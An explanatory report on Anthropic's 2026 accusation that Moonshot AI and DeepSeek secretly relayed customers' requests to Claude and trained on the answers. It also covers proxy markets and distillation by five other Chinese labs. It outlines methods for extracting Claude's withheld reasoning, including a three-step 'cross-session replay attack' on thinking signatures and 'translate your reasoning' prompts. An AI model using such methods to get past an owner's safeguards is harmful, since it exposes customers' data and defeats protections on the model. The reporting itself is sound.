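# Anthropic's report that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly sent customer requests to Claude

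## Who are the companies, and what happens when someone sends a request to an AI model?

In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused two Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and presenting Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Anthropic said both companies also saved such exchanges to train their models. The accusation takes up a few pages near the end of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report mostly about hackers, fraudsters and others who misused Claude. The report is dated 10 September and is 154 pages long, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

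The dispute is about what a company does with a request after it reaches the company's servers, a step customers cannot see.

### The companies and their models

Anthropic is based in San Francisco and sells Claude in several classes. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes Haiku as the fastest and cheapest, Sonnet as the model for everyday tasks, Opus as the model for work that needs a lot of reasoning, and Fable as the most capable class open to the general public. (Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to trusted organisations.) Customers who build software on Claude pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. Anthropic's current price list, in *Models overview*, starts at $0.10 per million input tokens for the newest Haiku and charges $4 for the newest Opus and $8 for the newest Fable. Output costs five times as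 much in each class. The accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek mostly concerns Opus.

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Running a model requires its weights, so people can use Claude only through Anthropic or a company that Anthropic has allowed to offer it.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the better known of the two abroad, drew wide attention in early 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Both companies sell access to models on their own servers, as Anthropic does, but they also publish the weights of most of their models for anyone to download. Anthropic's figures for the two companies cover periods between May and July 2026, when these were their main models:

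| Model | On sale between May and July 2026 | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 series | until 25 May | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | throughout, but closed to new customers after K3's launch | yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | throughout | yes |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | from 12 June | yes, from the first day |
| Kimi K3 | from 16 July | only from 27 July |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | throughout | yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | throughout, with a retrained version from 31 July | yes |

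Moonshot AI's *Model List* gives the dates when Kimi models were discontinued and shows that an older series, moonshot-v1, stayed on sale until the end of August. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the weights of K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code are public. The main source for DeepSeek is the company's change log, *更新日志*. Fortune (2026) dates K3's launch to 16 July, while Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* dates it to 17 July.

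When a model's weights are public, other companies can run it, so a customer's request for "Kimi" need not go to Moonshot. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026), for example, offered K2.7 Code on its own service from the day of the model's release. For K3's first eleven days, Moonshot was selling the model but had not released its weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on the site where developers publish and download models, still showed a countdown to their release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted their arrival on 27 July. Until then, outsiders had no copy of K3 to run and compare with what Moonshot's servers returned.

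### From the keyboard to the model and back

Suppose a programmer wants a Kimi model to fix a program that keeps failing a test. The programmer will probably use a coding harness, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Anthropic makes one of the most popular, Claude Code; OpenCode is another. The harness runs on the programmer's computer, while the model runs on someone else's servers. Despite its name, Claude Code does not have to use Claude. According to a SitePoint tutorial, it reads an address and a key (a long password that identifies the paying account) from its settings and sends its requests to that address.

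The harness communicates with the model's servers through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Each API has a format that sets how requests and replies are laid out. So many tools now use Anthropic's format that other companies have copied it. Modular's *Anthropic-compatible API* defines such an API as one that replicates Anthropic's interface, request and response layout, and way of checking who is calling. A tool built for Anthropic's format can then switch to another company's model with almost no change.

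Moonshot and DeepSeek both openly advertise such an API. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi in Claude Code* tells customers to enter Moonshot's address and a Moonshot key, then enter Kimi K2.7 Code wherever Claude Code would otherwise name an Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* gives nearly the same instructions for DeepSeek's models. The arrangement was in place during the months that Anthropic describes. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4 on 24 April, it announced that the model worked with Claude Code and OpenCode. A customer who follows either guide is using Anthropic's harness as a front end for a Chinese model and has no reason to expect any request to reach Claude.

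A request is a block of structured text. It names a model, sets a maximum length for the answer, and contains standing instructions for the model and the conversation so far. DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* tells developers to include the conversation history with every request. When the model outputs an instruction to read a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the next request. After a few steps, a request can contain much of a company's source code, along with any passwords in the files. A programmer can, with some effort, inspect all of this, including the address it is sent to, because the request leaves from the programmer's own machine.

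Anthropic's report counts exchanges, each consisting of a request to a model and its response. Repairing one program this way may take dozens of exchanges, so the count measures traffic and is a poor guide to how many people sent it.

Some customers place a routing service between the harness and the model. This is a legitimate intermediary that offers many companies' models through one API, usually with one key and one bill. A well-known example is OpenRouter, which Willison (2026) linked to in August in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* because DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page for its new model. MindsHub's *Kimi K3 in Claude Code* describes a smaller service that accepts requests in Anthropic's format and passes them to whichever model the customer has chosen from its catalogue. The customer sees the routing service's address and the name in the catalogue. The customer relies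 on the routing service for what happens to the request after that, and the routing service relies on the company that runs the model.

The request then arrives at that company's servers, and the customer can't see what happens next. Software checks the key, charges the account, reads the name of the requested model and sends the text to a machine that runs a model. The company decides which model that is, whatever name the customer gave. DeepSeek openly substitutes models in some cases. According to its documentation, its servers use V4-Pro to answer requests that name a Claude Opus model, and the cheaper V4-Flash for requests that name any other Claude model. V4-Flash also answered requests for two older names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, until DeepSeek retired them on 24 July. Without the documentation, customers would have had no direct way to see these substitutions.

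The servers can also detect which harness sent a request. According to the same documentation, DeepSeek may raise the limit on answer length for certain requests from Claude Code or OpenCode. DeepSeek therefore sorts requests by harness for ordinary technical reasons, and doing so is not in itself a sign of misconduct.

Finally, the answer travels back along the same route. It may be text for the programmer or an instruction to the harness, such as a command to run, and it comes with a count of the tokens used. A later version of Moonshot AI's guide suggests that the programmer check the set-up by typing a status command in Claude Code, which should display Moonshot's address and the name of Kimi K3. But the customer entered both of those values during set-up. The guide also suggests sending a short greeting. A normal reply shows that the connection works and that some model has answered,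 but it doesn't identify the model. On-screen labels are generally a poor guide to which model is answering. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API in Codex and Claude Code* (2026) warns that OpenAI's desktop app may display "Custom" when a Kimi model is in use.

So the programmer can see what was sent, where it went first and what came back, but has to trust that the advertised model wrote the answer and that the company did not send the text to anyone else. The company's server can forward the request to another company's API as a customer, and the programmer's address, key, label and bill would stay the same.

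### Anthropic's ban and the market in proxy services

Moonshot and DeepSeek could not simply have opened accounts with Anthropic, because its terms of service rule out use from a number of countries, including China, Russia and Iran. For some time Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", wherever they operate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (5 September 2025) described the change as a widening of existing restrictions.

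Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and access to Claude could help Chinese companies improve their own AI. The ban is Anthropic's rule about whom it will serve, so it applies even if a Chinese company tells its customers that it uses Claude.

Many developers in China still want to use Claude despite the ban, and proxy services sell them access. A proxy service lets customers, often in countries where the model's owner does not allow access, use a model through accounts that the service controls. In China people call these services "transfer stations" (中转站). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of such sellers, attributes their growth to regional restrictions, high official prices and payment barriers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found them selling openly on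 sites such as GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, at prices as low as a tenth of Anthropic's.

A seller who paid full price for Claude could not stay in business reselling it at a tenth of that price. How the sellers get their accounts may partly explain their low prices. Anthropic says that proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. According to Anthropic, many operators also make money by saving their customers' conversations with the model and selling them to AI developers.

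Anthropic and ChinaTalk disagree about how far Chinese AI companies drive this market. Anthropic's first disclosure about Chinese laboratories, in February 2026, described a single proxy network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk objects that Anthropic mistook proxies for a tool that a few laboratories had designed to extract American models, when those laboratories are a small part of a much larger grey market with many kinds of customer. One case elsewhere in Anthropic's September report is consistent with ChinaTalk's view. An account used to draft a grant application for virus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. When a request comes through a proxy, Anthropic can learn very little from the account name about who wrote it and has to work that out from other signs.

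### Distillation, relaying and replaying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often use this standard, legitimate technique to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Traces are valuable for distillation because they give the student model the steps as well as the result. Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's raw traces from customers.

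A customer's words can end up with another company's model in two ways, relaying and replaying. Suppose the programmer with the failing test has paid for a model from company A. In relaying, A sends the request to company B's model while the programmer waits, then returns B's repair under the name of A's model. In replaying, A's own model makes the repair, so the programmer gets an answer from the model they paid for, but A keeps a copy of the conversation. Some weeks later, A sends that copy to B's model and collects the new answers, which the programmer never sees, as training material.

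Both relaying and replaying send the programmer's code to company B, but only relaying also deceives the programmer about which model did the work. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of relaying. It describes replaying by a third Chinese company, Xiaomi, and says its investigation did not indicate that Xiaomi had served Claude's answers to its users. Anthropic uses these terms more loosely, and also writes of "relayed traffic" in Xiaomi's case.

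## What did Anthropic say Moonshot and DeepSeek did?

Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which looks for misuse of Claude, wrote the September report. It covers operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of how people misuse Claude. They include a Russian-speaking spy who used AI to rebuild malware whenever security software detected it, and a Chinese studio that filled more than 20 dating apps with AI personas. Anthropic gives each group a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Moonshot is GTG-16002 and DeepSeek is GTG-16001.

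The last part of the report, on distillation, begins with a general account of how Chinese laboratories get Claude's outputs, then covers Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax in turn. Anthropic says laboratories send requests through proxy services, buy transcripts from resellers, and in some cases reroute their own users' requests to Claude to collect the resulting exchanges. Anthropic therefore treats rerouting mainly as a way to gather training material, and the deception of customers as a side effect.

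According to Anthropic, the laboratories most want Claude's reasoning traces. One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the ones that had worked in a larger campaign. Another obtained the traces by telling Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more technical method.

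### Moonshot

Anthropic says Moonshot "silently forwarded customer requests to Claude" instead of processing them with Kimi, then showed Claude's responses to the customers. Anthropic gives a figure for only one episode, a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority of them to Opus. The rest presumably went to Haiku or Sonnet, because Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos classes, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's.

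Anthropic says Moonshot got around the ban on Chinese companies by using a proxy service's network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A relayed request would therefore have gone from the customer to Moonshot's servers, then to an account in the network, and then to Anthropic, with the answer coming back the same way. The accounts' apparent locations don't indicate where Moonshot's customers were.

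Anthropic does not say when the ten days were, which Kimi models the customers had asked for, or whether they were using Moonshot's chat app or its API. The case description contains no evidence for or against a link to the launch of Kimi K3, which came in mid-July, before the model's weights were public.

Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and built a pipeline to recover Claude's reasoning traces from them for training. Anthropic withholds these traces from Claude's answers and instead sends a reference to each one, which it calls a thinking signature. When a later request in the same conversation includes the signature, Anthropic's servers use it to look up the trace.

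According to Anthropic, Moonshot turned this mechanism around in three steps:

1. It saved the signature that came with one of Claude's answers.
2. It opened a new session with Claude.
3. It prompted Claude to convert the signature back into the full reasoning trace.

Anthropic calls this a "cross-session replay attack". Moonshot was sending back part of an answer that Claude had already given, which is different from replaying customers' conversations. If the method worked on a saved exchange, Moonshot got a real customer's request, Claude's answer and the reasoning that led to it.

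Anthropic says Moonshot's pipeline also extracted traces "harvested through other means" than relaying customer requests, but does not specify those means. A good deal of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot in the totals below may therefore not have come from customer requests.

Anthropic is less sure of the secrecy than some of its wording suggests. It says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers, yet it also writes that customers thought they were using a Kimi model and that one engineer at a state-owned company had no way of knowing otherwise. Anthropic could see requests arriving through fraudulent accounts, but those would not show what Moonshot had told the people who wrote them. Moonshot says in its published customer guides that requests go to Kimi, which fits Anthropic's claim that customers did not know.

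### DeepSeek

Anthropic gives fewer numbers for DeepSeek, but is more specific about whose requests went to Claude. It says that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text showing that they came from a coding harness, and names Claude Code, OpenCode and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents. It says DeepSeek tagged the users who sent these requests, then relayed requests from selected tagged users to Opus.

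Recognising a harness is routine, so the allegation is about what DeepSeek did next. On this description, DeepSeek would not have tagged someone typing a question into its chat website, because no harness was involved, but it could have tagged a programmer who had followed its guide to using its models in Claude Code. Anthropic does not say how DeepSeek chose among the tagged users, what fraction it chose, or when the practice began.

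Anthropic states outright that Moonshot's customers saw Claude's responses. For DeepSeek, it says so in the heading of the case ("DeepSeek serves Claude instead of its own models") and calls the tactics similar to Moonshot's, but below the heading it describes only the relaying of requests, not what customers received. A company could in principle send a customer's request to two models at once, return its own model's answer and keep the other for training. The customer's data would be just as exposed, but the customer would get the model they paid for. Anthropic's heading rules this out, and there is no reason to think it was careless, but Anthropic gives no further detail on what DeepSeek's customers received.

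Anthropic says DeepSeek also saved exchanges and built a pipeline to extract reasoning traces, using the same signature method as Moonshot. According to Anthropic, this gave DeepSeek the full text of the reasoning instead of only a summary. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, did not inform its customers, and that they were "likely" unaware.

In its general account of distillation, Anthropic writes that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot "fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude" and trained on the responses. Taken literally, this describes replaying conversations that the companies' own models had already answered. In the case descriptions, however, only Xiaomi replays customers' conversations, while Moonshot and DeepSeek pass on live requests. Perhaps Moonshot and DeepSeek did both, or perhaps Anthropic combined two practices in one sentence. The case descriptions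 are more detailed, so they are the better guide to what Anthropic alleges.

### What the figures count

Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, as part of what it calls "distillation attacks". It does not break down these totals. They would include requests sent to extract traces, any other queries made to produce training data, and any relayed requests Anthropic counted.

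The figure of almost 300,000 is much narrower, counting only the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Anthropic in ten days. Anthropic doesn't say, even roughly, how many requests DeepSeek passed on.

Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of the Moonshot episode:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Relayed requests per day (300,000 over 10 days) | about 30,000 |
| Relayed requests per account over the ten days (300,000 over 5,380 accounts) | about 56 |
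| Relayed requests per account per day | between 5 and 6 |
| Relayed requests as a share of Moonshot's attributed total (300,000 of 23 million) | about 1.3% |

The averages per account hold only if the whole network was carrying relayed requests during those ten days. If some accounts were idle, or came into use only after Anthropic had banned others, the active ones carried more. Still, five or six requests a day is very light use, since a programmer repairing one program with a coding harness can easily send more than that in an hour. Spreading traffic this thinly would make each account look like it belonged to an occasional user.

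The 1.3% figure assumes that the ten days fell between May and July, which Anthropic does not state. It also covers only one episode, which Anthropic introduces with the words "in one instance", so there may have been others. If Moonshot had relayed requests at the same rate on all 92 days from the start of May to the end of July, which is a generous guess, it would have relayed about 2.8 million, or 12% of the total. Most of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would still have been something other than relayed customer requests. Only a much higher rate of relaying outside those ten days would change this, and Anthropic reports none.

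A relayed request can also add more than one exchange to the total. If Moonshot saved the answer and later opened a new session with Claude to recover the trace, that session added at least one more. Anthropic does not say how often this happened.

The share of Kimi's customers who were affected can't be worked out, because Anthropic gives neither the number of customers behind the 300,000 requests nor the number Kimi had in those ten days. The requests could have come from 300,000 people who each asked one question. If they came from programmers whose harnesses sent 50 requests for each task, they would amount to 6,000 tasks, perhaps from a few thousand people or fewer. The share of Kimi's requests that went to Claude is also unknown, because Moonshot knows how many requests it handled but Anthropic could see only the ones that reached it.

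The two totals also don't show which company did more. Moonshot's total is larger but covers up to three months, an average of about 250,000 exchanges a day if the period was the full 92 days. DeepSeek's covers two weeks, at about 860,000 a day. Anthropic does not explain why it counted DeepSeek's exchanges over only two weeks. It may have chosen the busiest two weeks, or it may have been able to attribute exchanges reliably only on those days, so scaling the figure up to a quarter or a year would be a mistake.

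### The other five companies

Anthropic accuses all seven companies of illicit distillation, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are the only two it accuses of relaying. The other five got Claude's outputs by other routes:

| Company | Method that Anthropic describes | Exchanges attributed | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning | over 151 million, May to July | more than 3,500 at the daily peak |
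| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Extracting reasoning traces, then using Claude to clean them | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Replaying its customers' conversations | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Running a proxy service, apparently to collect its users' exchanges | none given | none given |
| SenseTime | Buying transcripts from data vendors | none given | none given |

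Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, accounts for about four-fifths of the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's totals, though this share is only a rough guide because the totals cover different periods. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added to every request a fixed prompt that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, then turned the results into training data for three versions of Qwen. At the peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 850 per account, compared with five or six per account for Moonshot's relaying. Anthropic does not suggest that Alibaba was passing these answers to Qwen customers.

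Zhipu's case is likewise about producing training data. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's system for cleaning reasoning traces. It says Zhipu also used Claude to grade other models' outputs, filter training data and write training tasks. Zhipu first tried to use Fable for cybersecurity work, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered and switched to an older Opus model and a competitor's leading model.

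The phone maker Xiaomi's case is most similar to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's, because its customers' conversations also reached Claude. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved the full requests and responses from people using its MiMo models and later ran the sessions through Claude to make training data. It says many of those people had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. As far as Anthropic's investigation showed, Xiaomi's customers got answers only from MiMo.

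Anthropic's case against Xiaomi is partly based on timing. Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial, which it later extended, and most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have used the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could replay.

MiniMax's arrangement was nearly the reverse of relaying. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to it to set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Users had asked for an American model, but Anthropic says they were not told who owned the service. Anthropic infers from the set-up that MiniMax wanted to save their exchanges. SenseTime needed no customers of its own because it bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged. Anthropic gives no exchange count for SenseTime, perhaps because the transcripts would have come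 from other people's use of Claude.

Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which it takes as a sign that different organisations buy from the same proxy networks. An account count in these cases therefore measures the network a company used, including accounts that may also have served others.

### Errors in news coverage

News outlets picked up the accusation within hours, and several of them ran the figures or the methods together. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, did both in 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), whose title asks whether the companies secretly passed users' requests to Claude. The article puts the 5,380 accounts and the 23 million exchanges in a single sentence, directly after saying that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests instead of using Kimi, and it leaves out the 300,000. A reader would naturally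 conclude that Moonshot had relayed 23 million requests, about 77 times the number that Anthropic gives. The article then says that DeepSeek used a similar strategy and cites the 12.1 million exchanges, which likewise makes a total for distillation look like a count of relayed requests. (It also dates the report to 11 September, a day late.)

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Moonshot's two figures separately, but does not clearly distinguish what each company is accused of. After describing how Moonshot passed requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, it says that Anthropic made "similar allegations" against DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. That is right for DeepSeek, but the allegations against the other four are similar only in that Anthropic also accuses them of distillation. Nothing in Anthropic's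 report supports the idea that all seven companies relayed their customers' requests.

The Reuters story by Jayaprakash (2026) correctly identifies Moonshot and DeepSeek as the companies accused of routing live customer conversations through Claude. But it says they did this "rather than running bulk queries", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks and describes pipelines at both companies for extracting reasoning traces. The relaying happened alongside bulk collection. The story also mentions only the use of Claude's responses as training data, and omits the accusation that most concerns paying customers, that the answers they saw came from another company's model.

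These early stories also let us check whether Anthropic has since changed its claims. The web version of the report still has the main figures that the outlets published on 10 and 11 September. The Next Web gives the same three numbers for Moonshot, 金融界 gives the same total for DeepSeek, and Jayaprakash gives the same total, daily peak and account count for Alibaba. The passages that The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted on 11 September also match the web version's wording, including the sentence about DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot feeding their users' conversations into Claude. The unclear mixture of relaying and replaying in that sentence was therefore there from the start.

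## Why would a company answer its customers with a rival's model?

Anthropic says the companies relayed requests to collect training data. Two other reasons are plausible, although Anthropic suggests neither. A company might want to give some customers better answers than its own model could produce, or it might lack the computing power to answer everyone. The best available way to test the three explanations is to compare each with the conduct Anthropic describes.

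### How a saved answer trains a model

The programmer's test from the earlier example might fail because a function subtracts two numbers instead of adding them. The company sends the request, including the code and the failed test, to the teacher model, which replaces "a - b" with "a + b" in its answer. The company saves the request and the answer as a pair. After collecting many pairs, it discards the ones that look wrong or useless, then adjusts the student's weights so that, given the same requests, the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answers.

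A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from a number, the loss, that is high when the student gives the teacher's answer a low probability:

`L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here x is the request, y is the teacher's answer, y_t is the token at position t in that answer, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the request and the answer so far. The sum Σ_t adds the natural logarithms (log) of these probabilities over the whole answer. These logarithms are never positive, so the minus sign turns their sum into a penalty, which would be zero if the student gave every token in the answer a probability of 1.

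Suppose the answer has only three tokens, "a", "+" and "b", and the student has so far leaned towards the minus sign:

| Token | Probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| + | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss (sum) | | 2.41 | | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement comes from the plus sign, where the student differed most from the teacher. The chance that the student writes the whole answer, which is the product of the three probabilities, rises from 9% to about 40%. Real training makes much smaller adjustments over a very large number of answers, and these adjustments also change how the student responds to similar requests.

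The formula uses only the teacher's text, so API access is enough. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, contrasts this with the original technique in his February 2026 Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In that technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which companies don't give API customers. Lambert would rather call today's practice training on synthetic data, and considers it perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model. American companies use Chinese models this way too. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

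How well the trained model performs depends partly on what a company keeps and discards from the transcripts. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares several ways of preparing a teacher model's reasoning for a student model. Correcting or replacing the reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers helped, but routinely giving the teacher the right answer in advance and asking for an explanation made the student worse. Longer traces also hurt. The full method did up to 10% better than simple distillation. The experiments assumed a tight memory limit, so the finding about length may not apply to a company with thousands of chips. They do show that raw transcripts still need a good deal of work.

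### What a live customer adds

Good prompts are harder to get than answers, and a company with paying customers receives such prompts all day. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts distillation datasets at around a million prompts and says that getting them is now often the hardest part, especially when each prompt needs a carefully built environment for the model to work in.

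According to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the laboratories in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February scripted long conversations to draw detailed answers out of Claude. Scripts cover what a laboratory thinks programmers will ask, while real sessions involve badly documented code, vague descriptions of faults and projects that someone needs to work. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about the logs that proxy services collect, which contain real engineering decisions, the surrounding code and outputs that a person has checked. The checked outputs help with filtering, because an answer was probably good if the test passes and the programmer moves on to something else.

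A company could get the same value from real requests by replaying saved conversations, as Xiaomi allegedly did, without deceiving anyone about which model had answered. That value does not by itself explain why Moonshot or DeepSeek would relay live requests.

A company may relay live requests because saved coding sessions are hard to replay with a different model. In a coding harness, each step depends on the result of the last command. If the teacher tries to open a file that the original model never opened, the saved conversation won't contain that file's contents. Xiaomi seems to have run into this problem. Anthropic says that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' environments from the transcripts and to write both the developer's and the model's side of some conversations. A company that relays live requests can skip this reconstruction because the teacher's commands run on the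 customer's own computer, with real files and tests.

This is an inference, but it fits Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek selected particular users of coding harnesses and relayed their requests. A company that wanted whole sessions would have to do something similar, because sending Claude only occasional requests from a session would yield fragments.

Reasoning traces make each session more valuable because they show how the teacher found the fault and which explanations it ruled out. In the formula, the trace becomes part of y, so one request may supply thousands of tokens to learn from, compared with three for the answer alone. Lambert writes that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. Anthropic reports that both companies obtained reasoning it had tried to withhold.

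### What distillation gains in experiments

In two well-known demonstrations from early 2025, DeepSeek trained a set of small models on the output of its reasoning model, R1, and the s1 study trained an open model on a small collection of reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Experiments from 2026 use newer teacher models and show more clearly where the gains come from.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a test with a very small student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and traces from three commercial models. The researchers measured the student on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which has harder competition problems:

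| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Traces raised scores enormously on the school problems. But the starting score was below 1%, which suggests that the untrained student was barely producing usable answers, so some of the gain may reflect learning to set out a solution at all. On the harder problems, most of the gain came from questions and answers alone, and traces added between one and five percentage points. Summaries of traces also helped, but less than full traces, so a company that shows only a summary of its model's reasoning makes distillation less effective without preventing it.

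In one experiment, distillation mostly helped the student model choose among answers it could already produce. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on 1,273 medical exam questions before and after distillation, asking each question 64 times and counting the most frequent answer as final. The average share of correct answers among the 64 rose from 71.4% to 76.2%. Distillation corrected 159 wrong final answers and made 40 right ones wrong, a net gain of about 9% of the questions. For most of the 159, the correct option had been the model's second most frequent choice before distillation, and questions it had never answered correctly rarely changed. The model's written reasoning became less reliable even as its answers improved.

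A teacher model's own reasoning traces may not even be the best training material. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter student usually programmed better after training on Fable 5's answers paired with reasoning in the style of the student's own model family than after training on Fable 5's actual reasoning.

These student models are far smaller than the models Moonshot and DeepSeek sell. A weak student can improve a lot by imitating almost any strong model, but one already close to its teacher has less to gain. The experiments make it believable that the companies wanted training data, but they don't measure how much Claude's answers improved Kimi or DeepSeek's V4.

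### How much of the companies' progress could it explain?

Anthropic thinks the benefit of distillation is large. Its February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), says that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. In September, Anthropic added that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It listed tool use, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning as areas that benefit. But it gave no design or numbers for this research, so outsiders can't tell how capable the student model was before training or how many exchanges it was trained on.

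Several people who build or follow open models think that distillation explains much less. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect has been oversold. On this account, distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. In that stage the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, so a teacher's answers are little use there. The post points to DeepSeek's own history. Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning traces to start from. It was less efficient and a bit rough, but it worked. (Zyphra distils other companies' models too, as the post says, which gives its author both practical experience and a reason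 to think the practice harmless.)

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, also doubts that distillation was a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories achieve after a model's basic training. Lambert grants that distilling from the best model in some area can bring a massive improvement to a laboratory that has no training process for that area. But a given teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse, and Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. The US government has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable, but researchers criticised the accusation for lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

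In February, Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and Lambert argued in Interconnects that this was barely a substantive experiment and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That part of Lambert's argument no longer holds. The total Anthropic now gives for two weeks of July is about 80 times as large, or between 120 and 300 billion tokens at Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. In February, Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together and called that a substantial amount, enough to meaningfully improve a model. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Many of the new exchanges probably went into recovering reasoning traces, so the usable data would be smaller, but DeepSeek's collection is still too large to dismiss as a side project. The argument about reinforcement learning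 still stands because it doesn't depend on volume.

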